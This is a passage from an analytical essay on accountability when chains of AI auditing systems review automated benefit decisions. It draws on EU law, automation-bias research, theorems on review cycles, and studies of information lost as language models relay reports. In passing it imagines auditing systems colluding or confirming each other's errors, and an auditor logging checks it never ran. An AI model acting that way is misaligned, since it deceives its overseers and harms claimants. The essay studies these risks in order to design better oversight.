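Thompson would go further and create new posts for named overseers, each accountable for monitoring how an organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. He concedes that this adds more hands, although their duties would be precisely defined. He criticises the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks for refusing to blame individuals. It attributed much of the failure to a general lack of imagination, so reformers couldn't tell from its findings which posts to redesign. The benefits agency could name one officer for each of its three systems and a fourth for faults that run through all of them, such as a register full of old addresses. The woman would then at least know whom to ask. But if the fourth officer couldn't stop D or correct the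 register, the agency would only have created another crumple zone.

The second rule is harder to satisfy than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They think people can always check a system this way if they can read both the laws the agency works from and the results it produces. In their example, a program highlights disputed points in two documents, and a person checks the result against the originals. An officer could check the woman's refusal the same way and still approve it, because the file contains her old address and nothing that contradicts it.

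The third rule concerns the variety of moral outlooks among officials, which auditing systems could easily damage. Some officials question instructions or expose wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread automation could reduce this variety and with it a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies.

### Putting a person in the chain

Many organisations respond to these problems by having a person review what the software does. The Etzionis wanted people to keep ultimate authority, and European law requires human involvement in many automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has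 explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects. If no person considers it, it remains a solely automated decision no matter how many auditing systems approve it, so Article 22 would still apply to the agency even with A1 and A2 in place. The agency would probably need a statute that authorised D and protected claimants.

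An organisation might try to avoid the article by buying a score from another company and having an employee make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such an arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant an unfavourable score, and the lender refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

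The same reasoning could apply to an audit chain. If a contractor ran A1 and the agency's officers cancelled almost every payment that A1 flagged, the flag might count as the decision, even though the officers signed the cancellations. This is an inference from a case about private credit scoring, and a court would have to decide whether to extend that case's reasoning to audit chains.

### How well people review automated decisions

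A right to human intervention is worth little if the reviewer accepts whatever the software produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. The researchers varied the task design, participants' incentives and the quality of the AI's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did, and people who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through.

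The participants were labelling data, and nobody's income depended on their work, so the result may not carry over to caseworkers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect caseworkers to do better. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

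Expertise doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency therefore can't assume its reviewers will use the software's output sensibly, since they may follow it too closely or gradually stop using it.

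Working conditions matter too. Adensamer and colleagues report that organisations that introduce decision software expect staff to decide faster and handle more cases. They also describe a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a diagnostic system that had previously worked well. All of them checked it too little, at least to some extent. This complacency is especially likely when people watch a system passively and intervene only if something goes wrong.

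An audit chain would put its last human reviewer in this position. Suppose an officer re-reads randomly chosen files at ten minutes each. Among D's original decisions, one in 20 is wrong, so the officer would find an error about every three hours and twenty minutes. After A1 has removed most of the errors, one in 96 is wrong, and the officer would find one about every 16 hours. After A2, 200 errors remain among 95,200 decisions, or one in 476, so the officer would find one about every 79 hours, which is two weeks of full-time work. As the auditing systems improve, it becomes harder for a person to stay alert for the errors they miss.

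Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare searching for errors in fluent AI-generated text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. They describe a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and takes over when one produces a flagged response. The therapist has little control over the conversations but is responsible if one goes wrong. A human reviewer in the benefits agency could be in the same position, and H could then blame the officer who approved the woman's refusal after ten minutes with a misleading file.

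### From human oversight to institutional oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

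These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for benefits and credit systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that better instructions for overseers would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 oversight policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can use a human reviewer to justify a faulty system, and the reviewer can then take the blame that belongs to the officials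 who adopted it. The experiments on experts suggest that this is too pessimistic for some kinds of work, but they don't bear on his point about blame.

Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. The benefits agency could collect some of the evidence by planting wrong refusals among its officers' files, much as it could test A1. If the officers missed most of them, the agency couldn't cite human review as a reason to let D decide.

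## The case for review from outside and below

Green's proposal would put the agency's plans before the public only until D was in use. After that, the chain of review would still end at H, whom nobody reviews. Some political scientists and economists think this gap matters more than whether the reviewers are people or programs. They argue that supervision from above can never reach whoever is at the top, so an organisation that wants all its members to be accountable needs some review from outside the chain or from the people below it. *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, by the political scientists Bendor and Swistak (2024), gives the clearest statement of this argument, in mathematical form.

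### Why a chain leaves somebody unreviewed

Bendor and Swistak represent an organisation as a set of members joined by arrows. An arrow from one member to another means that the first reviews the second's performance. A member may have several reviewers, and two members may review each other. The model only requires that nobody reviews themselves and that the arrows connect all the members into a single network. Bendor and Swistak note that some members could be artificial agents, so D, A1 and A2 fit the model as well as H does.

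An organisation has universal accountability if every member has at least one reviewer. It has a review cycle if a path of "who reviews whom" returns to its starting point, as when legislators review judges and judges review legislators. Theorem 1 states that no finite organisation can have universal accountability without a review cycle. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any member and ask who reviews them. Move to that reviewer and ask again.
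2. If the answer is ever "nobody", the organisation has an unreviewed member and lacks universal accountability.
3. If there is always an answer, the list of names keeps growing. In an organisation with *n* members, a list of *n* + 1 names must contain the same name twice.
4. The part of the path between the two appearances of that name is a review cycle.

In the benefits agency, the path from D runs through A1 and A2 and ends at H. The agency could add an auditing system, A3, between A2 and H, but the path would still end at H. If A3 reviewed H instead, nobody would review A3, and adding another level above A3 would leave that level unreviewed.

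The theorem has two exceptions, neither of much use to an agency. An organisation with infinitely many members could number them and have each member review the one before. A society could also exempt from review anyone it believed to be perfect. Bendor and Swistak think that religious monarchies reconciled accountability with absolute rule by having everyone answer to the king and the king answer to a God who needed no reviewer. A vendor who claimed that A3 was too accurate to need an auditor would be relying on this second exception.

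A strict hierarchy leaves only one member unreviewed, but that member reviews everybody else, directly or through others. An incompetent leader can therefore stay in office indefinitely and protect incompetent friends. Bendor and Swistak give the example of Kaiser Wilhelm II, who knew too little about war to review the German General Staff and answered to neither parliament nor voters. After the military sidelined him in 1916, two generals effectively headed the government, and they answered to nobody either.

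### Closing the loop

An organisation can satisfy universal accountability quite easily by having the members at the top review each other. Suppose the agency took H out of the chain and let A1 and A2 review each other. D, A1 and A2 would then all have a reviewer, but the two auditing systems would form a closed group that answered to no one else. Bendor and Swistak compare such a group to a Roman triumvirate in which Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar.

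They call a closed group of this kind an oligarchy. Its members review everyone outside it, directly or through others, but nobody outside reviews them, and no smaller group within it fits the same description. They worry mainly that the members will collude, as an auditor and the party it audits also can. But A1 and A2 could do damage without colluding. If both relied on the register that lists the woman's old address, each would confirm that the other had been right to approve the decision to refuse her.

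By Theorem 2, an organisation avoids both a single unaccountable ruler and an unaccountable group if and only if a path of reviews leads from each member to every other member.

To see why, suppose that the woman whom D refused belongs to the organisation, as a citizen of the state that runs the agency, and that no path of reviews leads from her to H. A list of H, everyone who reviews H, everyone who reviews those reviewers, and so on would not include her. Nobody off the list reviews anybody on it, because any such reviewer would already be on the list. The list is therefore a closed group, one that answers only to itself. Now suppose instead that paths lead from everyone to everyone. Any path from a person outside a group to a person inside it must include a step where an outsider reviews an insider, so no group can be closed.

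Bendor and Swistak regard mutual and pervasive accountability as the essence of democracy. Weber's bureaucracy promotes and dismisses officials on merit, which requires somebody to judge their work. If that principle has no exceptions, they argue, it leads to a democratic system, because someone must judge the people at the top too. In their view, a department can still be a strict hierarchy internally, provided that outsiders review its leaders, as civilians review the generals of an army in a democracy.

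The benefits agency could meet the condition if a minister reviewed H, the legislature reviewed the minister and voters reviewed the legislature. D already judges the voters who claim benefits, so the arrows would form one large loop. But the woman's path to D would run through the legislature, the minister, H, A2 and A1. She would formally review D by voting every few years for a party that might replace a minister who might question H. Bendor and Swistak reply that large institutions can't work without indirect review, and that anyone who rejects a large democracy on this ground is setting a utopian standard. They are surely right that citizens can't all review each other directly, since even 1,000 people would need 999,000 reviews. But an arrangement can meet their condition without helping this woman.

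### Specialists reviewed by amateurs

A drawback of outside review is that outsiders often know less than the people they review. Few voters understand benefits law, and few legislators could tell a good machine-learning model from a bad one. Bendor and Swistak say a review contains a "Weberian tension" if the person under review has a specialty that the reviewer lacks. The term refers to Weber, who explored the problem without resolving it.

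They then show that a strict hierarchy has the same problem. An organisation with one person at the top can avoid Weberian tensions only if one member has mastered every specialty the others have. Becoming a top expert takes about ten years, so a 50-year career allows for at most five specialties. George Washington had a cabinet of four. Today's US cabinet has 24 members, with fields including energy and macroeconomics, but presidents acquire about as many specialties as they did in 1800.

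Adding review from below can require as little as one more review across specialties. In a benefits agency that employs programmers, lawyers and doctors, each with only one specialty, a hierarchy under a single chief needs at least two such reviews. If cycles of review connect everyone, including the chief, the minimum is three. In general, with *c* specialties, the minimum rises from *c* − 1 to *c*. A real organisation could have many more of these reviews, but a chief who objects to being reviewed by non-specialists probably also reviews work outside their own specialty.

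An organisation with several classes of specialists could avoid the tension by letting each class govern itself. Bendor and Swistak prove that the result would be an oligarchy of guilds whose heads didn't answer to one another. They cite the Japanese army and navy in the Second World War, which had sharply different aims and never reconciled them. In the agency, the programmers might optimise D for speed while the lawyers wrote rules that D couldn't apply.

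Bendor and Swistak mention in passing that the specialists whom amateurs review may now be AI agents. Software might avoid part of the problem because it doesn't need ten years to learn each field. If A2 knew the law, medicine and statistics involved in every decision, it could review both D and A1 without lacking any relevant specialty. But H would still have to review A2, and the more A2 knew, the less qualified H would be to do so. With a very capable auditing system, the tension would therefore be mostly between the software and the person in charge.

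Some of these reviews are easier than others. Bendor and Swistak call a tension "easy" if good information about performance is available and "hard" if it isn't. Reviewing the director of a veterans' hospital is easier than reviewing the US Secretary of State, because a hospital produces more and better evidence of its performance. H can judge A1 fairly easily by using the test with planted errors. It is much harder to judge whether D's criteria treat disabled claimants fairly, and an error count doesn't measure that.

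The word "amateur" is also somewhat unfair to claimants. The model counts specialties that people acquire through training. The woman knows nothing about D's design, but she knows where she lives, which is the only fact that D, A1 and A2 all got wrong in her case.

### What the arrows leave out

Every arrow in Bendor and Swistak's diagrams counts equally, whether the reviewer spends a week on a file or signs it unread. The model doesn't include what resources a review takes, how often it happens or whether the reviewer has any reason to do it well. Bendor and Swistak accept this loss of detail in exchange for a general result. To show how much reviews differ, they point out that Congress can impeach Supreme Court justices but rarely does, whereas career officials in developed countries face routine reviews. The theorems therefore identify structures in which somebody is certain to escape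 review, but they can't show that review works in the remaining structures.

Even frequent oversight may achieve little. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that the US Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But it treats oversight partly as a symbol and a signal to others, and a hearing can serve those purposes even if nothing changes in the agency. When several bodies can investigate, each also has a reason to leave the work to the others.

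Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for his work on designing institutions, dealt with the reviewer's motives in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. If the guards need guards, those guards need guards too, and the supply is limited.

Hurwicz treated enforcement as a problem in game theory. Economists often design rules under which no participant gains by switching from one permitted action to another. Hurwicz disagreed with those who called such rules self-enforcing, because people can also break them. His "true game" includes the forbidden moves as well as the permitted ones, and enforcement succeeds when the consequences make the forbidden moves less attractive. Suppose a contractor runs A1 and the agency pays it for each file checked.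 The contract allows faster or slower methods of checking, but in the true game the contractor can also log checks it never ran, and it has a reason to do so unless somebody is likely to find out.

Hurwicz described a real agency whose staff took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Everyone in that part of the agency had a reviewer, so a diagram of it would have looked sound up to that level. The arrangement ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting. According to Hurwicz, these officials didn't have to be unusually honest, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

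Hurwicz concluded from cases like this that the regress can stop, and he suggested several ways to stop it. Some guardians, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and have enough power or prestige to discourage misconduct below them. He thought that such people exist but are rare. Voters can act as guardians at the top because they suffer from bad enforcement and can remove the officials responsible. Some rules need no guard, such as one enforced by a device that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A cap on D's payments would be another such rule.

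Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. One watches the treasure, another watches that guard, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He thought the circle would succeed if being watched made each guard truthful. Bendor and Swistak reject the equivalent group of three because its members might collude. The disagreement is over whether Hurwicz's condition would hold, since guards who would rather share the treasure can watch each other closely and still steal it. A circle of auditing systems would need evidence that each one changes what the next one does. Any rewards and penalties that sustained the circle would also have to reach the people who build and run the systems.

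### Patrols and alarms

An outside body that reviews the agency has to decide how to look for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself. A lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare describes this method as centralised, active, direct and costly, with examples such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies on its behalf. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are often more efficient, so a legislature that conducts few patrols hasn't necessarily neglected its duty.

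An audit chain consists entirely of patrols. Software makes patrols much cheaper, which weakens the usual objection to them, but A1 and A2 can check only the files they have. In the imaginary agency, 200 wrong decisions remain after both have finished. Suppose 120 of these are wrongful refusals and 80 are overpayments. If 36 of the 120 people wrongly refused complain, along with 964 people whom D refused correctly, an officer has 1,000 complaints to read, which takes about a month at ten minutes each. If the claimants supply the missing facts, the officer can correct 36 errors. The same officer reading 1,000 randomly chosen files that both auditing systems had passed would come across about two errors.

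The invented numbers illustrate a real advantage. Complaints direct attention to files where somebody outside has reason to think something went wrong. They can also bring in evidence that no system in the chain has, such as a lease showing the woman's new address.

Alarms miss almost all the other errors. Few of the 80 people D overpaid will report it, and the remaining 84 people it wrongly refused stay silent, perhaps because they don't know D made a mistake or can't face an appeal. An agency that relied on complaints alone would hear mostly from confident claimants. It could also reduce complaints by approving every doubtful case, which would raise overpayments. Patrols can catch those overpayments, so the agency needs both methods.

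Outside scrutiny can also make officials behave worse. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as an example, describes a choice between internal overseers, who tend to be biased against the people the agency serves, and external monitoring, which makes officials worry too much about being investigated. The comparison doesn't favour either in general. For a benefits agency, it suggests that H's own auditors might accept refusals too readily, and that officers who fear an outside inquiry might take longer over every file or avoid decisions that could attract attention.

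Scholars also disagree about how much any form of oversight achieves. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe two camps. One assumes that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other points to the extensive use of oversight and assumes that it is sufficient. A complaint system helps the legislature only if legislators can tell justified complaints from mistaken ones, and in the example above more than 96% of the complaints are mistaken.

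### An inspection that bypasses management

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, thought that managers too needed a way around ordinary reporting. His Viable System Model describes what any organisation or organism needs to survive on its own. Its five main parts range from System One, the units that do the work, to System Five, which determines the identity of the whole. System Three manages the operating units day to day and has a separate channel called Three Star. In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) described this channel as sporadic intervention in actual operations, with audit as a typical function. cloudstreet-dev's online guide, *The Viable System Model*, explains that the channel bypasses normal reporting and so gives managers information that their subordinates might filter or delay.

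Beer based the model on the law of requisite variety, a principle from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. "Variety" means the number of states that a system can be in. A regulator that always responds in the same way can't reduce the variety of outcomes, and one with two responses can at best halve it. An agency that faces 30 kinds of disturbance and has five possible responses can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than six, so five responses aren't enough if only one outcome is acceptable.

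Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, illustrated the point with psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. More precise names didn't help doctors who had no different treatment to give. A1 and A2 could likewise send H a detailed account of every type of error, but the detail is wasted if H can only leave D running or switch it off. H also needs the power to correct the register, suspend one kind of refusal or reopen a group of cases.

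A channel like Beer's would let H inspect D's work directly instead of relying on A2's reports. H could visit an office once a month without warning, pick some refusals and telephone the claimants. This would probably reveal the old addresses sooner than adding another auditing system that read the same register. But H would still choose when to inspect and what to do about the results, so H would be better informed but still not accountable to anyone.

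Beer encountered this limit while applying the model in Chile in the early 1970s. He had thought of the president, Salvador Allende, as System Five, but Allende told him it was the people.

### Outside audits of AI developers

Governments and companies have recently applied the idea of outside review to AI. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of AI developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have the state enrol AI auditors and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, this reporting channel would be a fire alarm.

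On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, so the companies could later dismiss the auditor.

These measures concern companies that develop AI and their auditors, so they would not let a claimant challenge a refusal of benefits. They also leave the question in Theorem 1 open, because an external auditor whom nobody reviews would become the new top of the chain. The California bill's provision on misconduct is a partial answer.

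### The case for an unbroken chain of command

Defenders of hierarchy can accept the theorems' conclusion that somebody at the top escapes review and still argue that the drawbacks of the alternative are too great. An organisation sometimes has to coordinate many people quickly or order them to do something dangerous, and it can't do either if subordinates can challenge each instruction. Bendor and Swistak find this claim plausible. They also warn that imposing a review structure on an organisation from outside may make it worse at its job.

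Review cycles could also blur responsibility. If H answers to a minister, a court, an audit office and a claimants' board, their demands may conflict. The court might want more time for each case while the minister wants faster payments, and H could then blame either for the result. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) note in *Over-Accountability* that advocates of a "unitary executive" in the United States prefer a strong and accountable president as the remedy for excessive delegation to officials. Critics of aggressive judicial review similarly complain that it lets judges undo decisions made by elected politicians.

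This is a good argument against having too many reviewers, but it doesn't support a chain that ends at H. A strong president is accountable only because voters, Congress or the courts can do something about a bad one, so the argument already relies on a review cycle. The argument's advocates want one short cycle through a single powerful office. Bendor and Swistak's theorems don't count against this, provided the cycle reaches everybody.

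Separating review from command also removes much of the conflict over speed. D can pay claims immediately, A1 can correct D within seconds and H can issue orders that nobody below may refuse, while an outside body examines all of them afterwards. Danielsson and Uthemann's financial supervisors could keep their fast automated responses to a market crash and explain them to a legislature the following month. Delay is harder to avoid when the outside body needs to stop a decision before it takes effect. If a tribunal could suspend every disputed refusal, the agency might have to keep paying some ineligible people until the tribunal had heard their cases. Without that power, the woman might lose her home before anyone outside the agency had read her file.

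## Whether findings survive the route to the top

A legislature or court that examined the benefits agency would rely, as H does, largely on what the agency's own systems reported. Suppose A1 finds that hundreds of D's refusals rest on old addresses in the national register. H can act on the problem only if A2's report still includes that finding. Social scientists who studied large organisations in the 1960s gave two reasons to expect such findings to disappear before they reach the top. Subordinates may have a motive to leave them out, and messages deteriorate as they pass from one person to the next even if everyone is honest. Software may avoid the first problem but still have the second.

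### Why subordinates soften their reports

The economist Gordon Tullock drew on his nine years in the US Foreign Service to explain how officials behave. According to an Econlib essay summarising his account, government offices can't judge employees by what they add to profits, as companies partly can. Supervisors therefore tend to reward seniority, popularity and flattery, and subordinates learn to agree with their supervisors.

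In theory, each rank of a bureaucracy picks out the most important information it receives and passes it up, until a president gets a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence staff. Tullock objected, as Mises Wire recounts, that the theory doesn't account for whether each official has an incentive to pass on the best distillation. A report can be selective without containing anything false. If the official in charge of A1 had also recommended buying D, it would be safer for that official to send H the sentence "A1 corrected 4,000 errors last month" than "D can't cope with people who have moved house", though both are true and only the second would help H see what to fix.

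In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) reached similar conclusions by assuming that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some are "climbers" who want power, income and prestige, some are "conservers" who want to keep what they have, and others are loyal to a policy, an organisation or the whole country. Downs thought that all of them distort what they tell their superiors, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. He added that they know much of their organisation's work doesn't serve its official goals, and therefore fear thorough investigations by outsiders. H might not want to hear about the register either. Downs's claims are hypotheses, and he gave no measurements to support them.

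He also described how an organisation can maintain duplicate channels of information, or let its leaders bypass the levels in between, as Beer's inspection channel does. Downs thought leaders needed these remedies to find out how much the official channel was distorting information, even though both look wasteful. His book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), which gives the fuller theory, adds the remedy of correcting for a known bias. If H knows that a district office understates its backlog by a fifth, H can read a report of 800 waiting claims as 1,000. This works for numbers with a stable bias, but it can't restore a finding that the office never mentioned, and an office that learns of the correction can change its figures to offset it.

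According to Econlib, Tullock's preferred check was for superiors to review work at random and without warning. An official who might soon have to show H the underlying files has less reason to leave anything out.

### Williamson's model of control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that reports and orders would deteriorate even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. He called this control loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. The argument rests on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and after eighteen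 redrawings an owl had become a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

In Williamson's model, a subordinate effectively carries out a fraction α of a superior's intentions, where α is between 0 and 1. He assumed that α is the same at every level and that nothing lost at one level is recovered at the next. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers between top and bottom, so α^(*n* − 1) of the original intention survives.

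He used this to explain why firms don't grow forever. If every manager supervises *s* people, adding a level multiplies total wages by *s* but useful output by only α*s*. With α = 0.9, each new level raises the wage cost per unit of useful output by about 11%, and beyond some number of levels the firm loses money by growing.

Williamson believed that information also deteriorates on the way up, but his α measures how fully subordinates carry out their superiors' intentions, so applying his formula to audit findings is an adaptation. If every handover passes on 90% of the findings, four handovers pass on 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80%, they pass on about 41%. The imaginary agency has only two handovers, from A1 to A2 and from A2 to H, so at those rates 81% or 64% of A1's findings would reach H. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same formula to AI agents that delegate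 work to one another. Even a 3% loss at each handover adds up to about 14% after five handovers and 26% after ten.

The calculation assumes that losses are equal at every handover, that they are independent, and that findings have no other route to the top. Independence is the least likely of these to hold in an audit chain. Suppose A1 and A2 both omit problems with data from other agencies, and these problems make up 10% of A1's findings. A1 drops all of them and A2 has nothing further to drop, so 90% of the findings reach H, more than the formula predicts. But H never learns about the register, however short the chain is.

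A second route helps if it loses different findings from the first. Two independent routes that each deliver 66% of the findings would together deliver about 88%, which is the arithmetic behind Downs's duplicate channels. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated hierarchies of three to eleven levels and concluded that dual hierarchies suit small organisations and those with high staff turnover. Large organisations with low turnover did better with mentoring and close-knit groups of staff.

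Other economists disputed whether the losses have to multiply. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that effective monitoring could reduce errors, so that a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this on the ground that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their objection holds when the reader has only the copy. But if A1 passed on its raw records with its summary, A2 could compare the two and restore what the summary had left out. A loss at one handover would then no longer be permanent, and the losses would no longer multiply.

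Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also worry about the questions superiors ask. In their simulation, a boss with poor information makes poor requests, which bring back worse information. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, but only when they assumed that answers get worse faster than requests do. With a simple proportional relationship, control varied but didn't collapse. They also say that the model doesn't prove anything. The mechanism is still easy to imagine in the agency. If H asks A2 only for the number of corrected errors, A2's report would leave out the register.

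### What travels well

Some kinds of information may survive a hierarchy much better than others. The management scholar William Ouchi analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, distinguishing output control, where a superior judges results, from behaviour control, where the superior supervises how people do the job. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions.

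Ouchi measured how managers supervise, not whether the reports they receive are true, so his results only suggest what might happen to audit findings. If they apply here, H would receive A1's error count more or less intact but learn little about how A1 checks a file, and the count is the part of the report that contains the least information about old addresses.

### Chains of language models

A1 and A2 cannot be promoted, although the officials and vendors who configure them may hope to be. The two systems can also copy a file any number of times without changing a character, which none of Bartlett's participants could do. If A1 sent H its complete log, nothing would be lost, but the log would be too long for H to read. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases Downs's observation that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. So something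 has to shorten the log before it reaches H, and a language model is an obvious tool.

Researchers have tested how text changes as language models pass it along a chain, often with variants of the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tracked the tone, difficulty and length of texts and found that some properties drifted towards particular values, which they call attractors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that longer chains of translation distorted the text more, and that adding languages or models often made the distortion worse.

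An audit report has to preserve facts and doubts, and *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured how well both survive being passed along a chain of models. The study used a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 items marked in it, such as names, sums, vote counts, quotations and expressions of doubt. Each model received the previous model's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 items survived. The main names and places lasted best, while evidence, quotations, attributions and hedges tended to disappear. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost none of the lost items. People who read texts produced by such chains found them more polished and credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

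The losses don't fit Williamson's formula. If the loss rate were constant, ending with 8.8 of 26 items after 100 relays would mean losing about 1.1% at each relay, and about 21 items would remain after 20. In the experiment, most of the loss occurred within the first 20 relays, and the number then settled at around nine. The models seem to have applied much the same filter at each step, so later steps had little left to remove. In an audit chain, extra levels might therefore do less damage than the formula suggests, but the first level or two could remove a whole class of findings, including the auditor's doubts.

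The instruction to share only what is important probably explains much of this. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told each model to pass on the complete message instead. Each message was a synthetic work brief containing twelve facts, and was handed over six times. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested, and kept all of them when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A small model kept between 61% and 82%, equivalent to an α of about 0.92 to 0.97 per handover. An agency that saved money by running A2 on a small model might therefore lose findings that a better model would have kept.

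Zeng also tested whether later models would repair a mistake. After the third handover in the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Depending on the format, the wrong name was still there after the sixth handover in 83% to 100% of the chains. It had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts. This was a hard test because nothing else in the brief could have revealed the right name, but the woman's old address is the same kind of error. Zeng used one strong model and one small one, and real audit reports are less tidy than these briefs, so the exact percentages may differ in other settings.

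### Summaries written from summaries

A finding can also fail to reach the top because no single system has enough evidence to detect it. Suppose that in March A1 finds a dozen refusals based on old addresses in one district. They look like ordinary mistakes, so its monthly summary doesn't mention them. In April it finds another dozen and leaves them out too. Detecting the pattern requires both months' files, but A2 has only the two summaries.

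Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this problem with 56 small text games with hidden rules. A model that knows the rules nearly always does well, while one that doesn't know them usually fails on its first attempt, or "life". In the main test, eight agents played one life each. Each agent wrote the next a note of at most 300 characters, based only on its own life and the note it had inherited. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For most models, the chain ended up about where the single agent had been after four lives.

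Liu then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most. Scores are out of five and averaged over the last four lives.

| What each new agent received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
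| The full record and no note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Cutting the record to 300 characters caused some, but the largest loss came from writing each note from the previous note alone. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. It recovered only about 40% for a weaker model, which was also worse at summarising a long record.

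The notes help explain the scores. Once a note stated a rule correctly, the next note usually did too (87% to 89% of the time for the two strongest models). If a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only about one time in seven. About half of the wrong statements, or somewhat more, reappeared in the next note. Liu tried asking GPT-6.1 Sol to mark which rules it had verified, to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, and to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed or ruled out and what was still open. None of these instructions helped nearly as much as access to the record.

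Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work, and an audit report can be much longer than 300 characters. With 1,500 characters the ordinary chain did about as well as the short notes written from the full record, probably because longer notes had room for observations that nobody yet understood. The agency can apply this lesson fairly easily by storing A1's files and having A2 write every report from them, instead of updating last month's.

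### When to go back to the files

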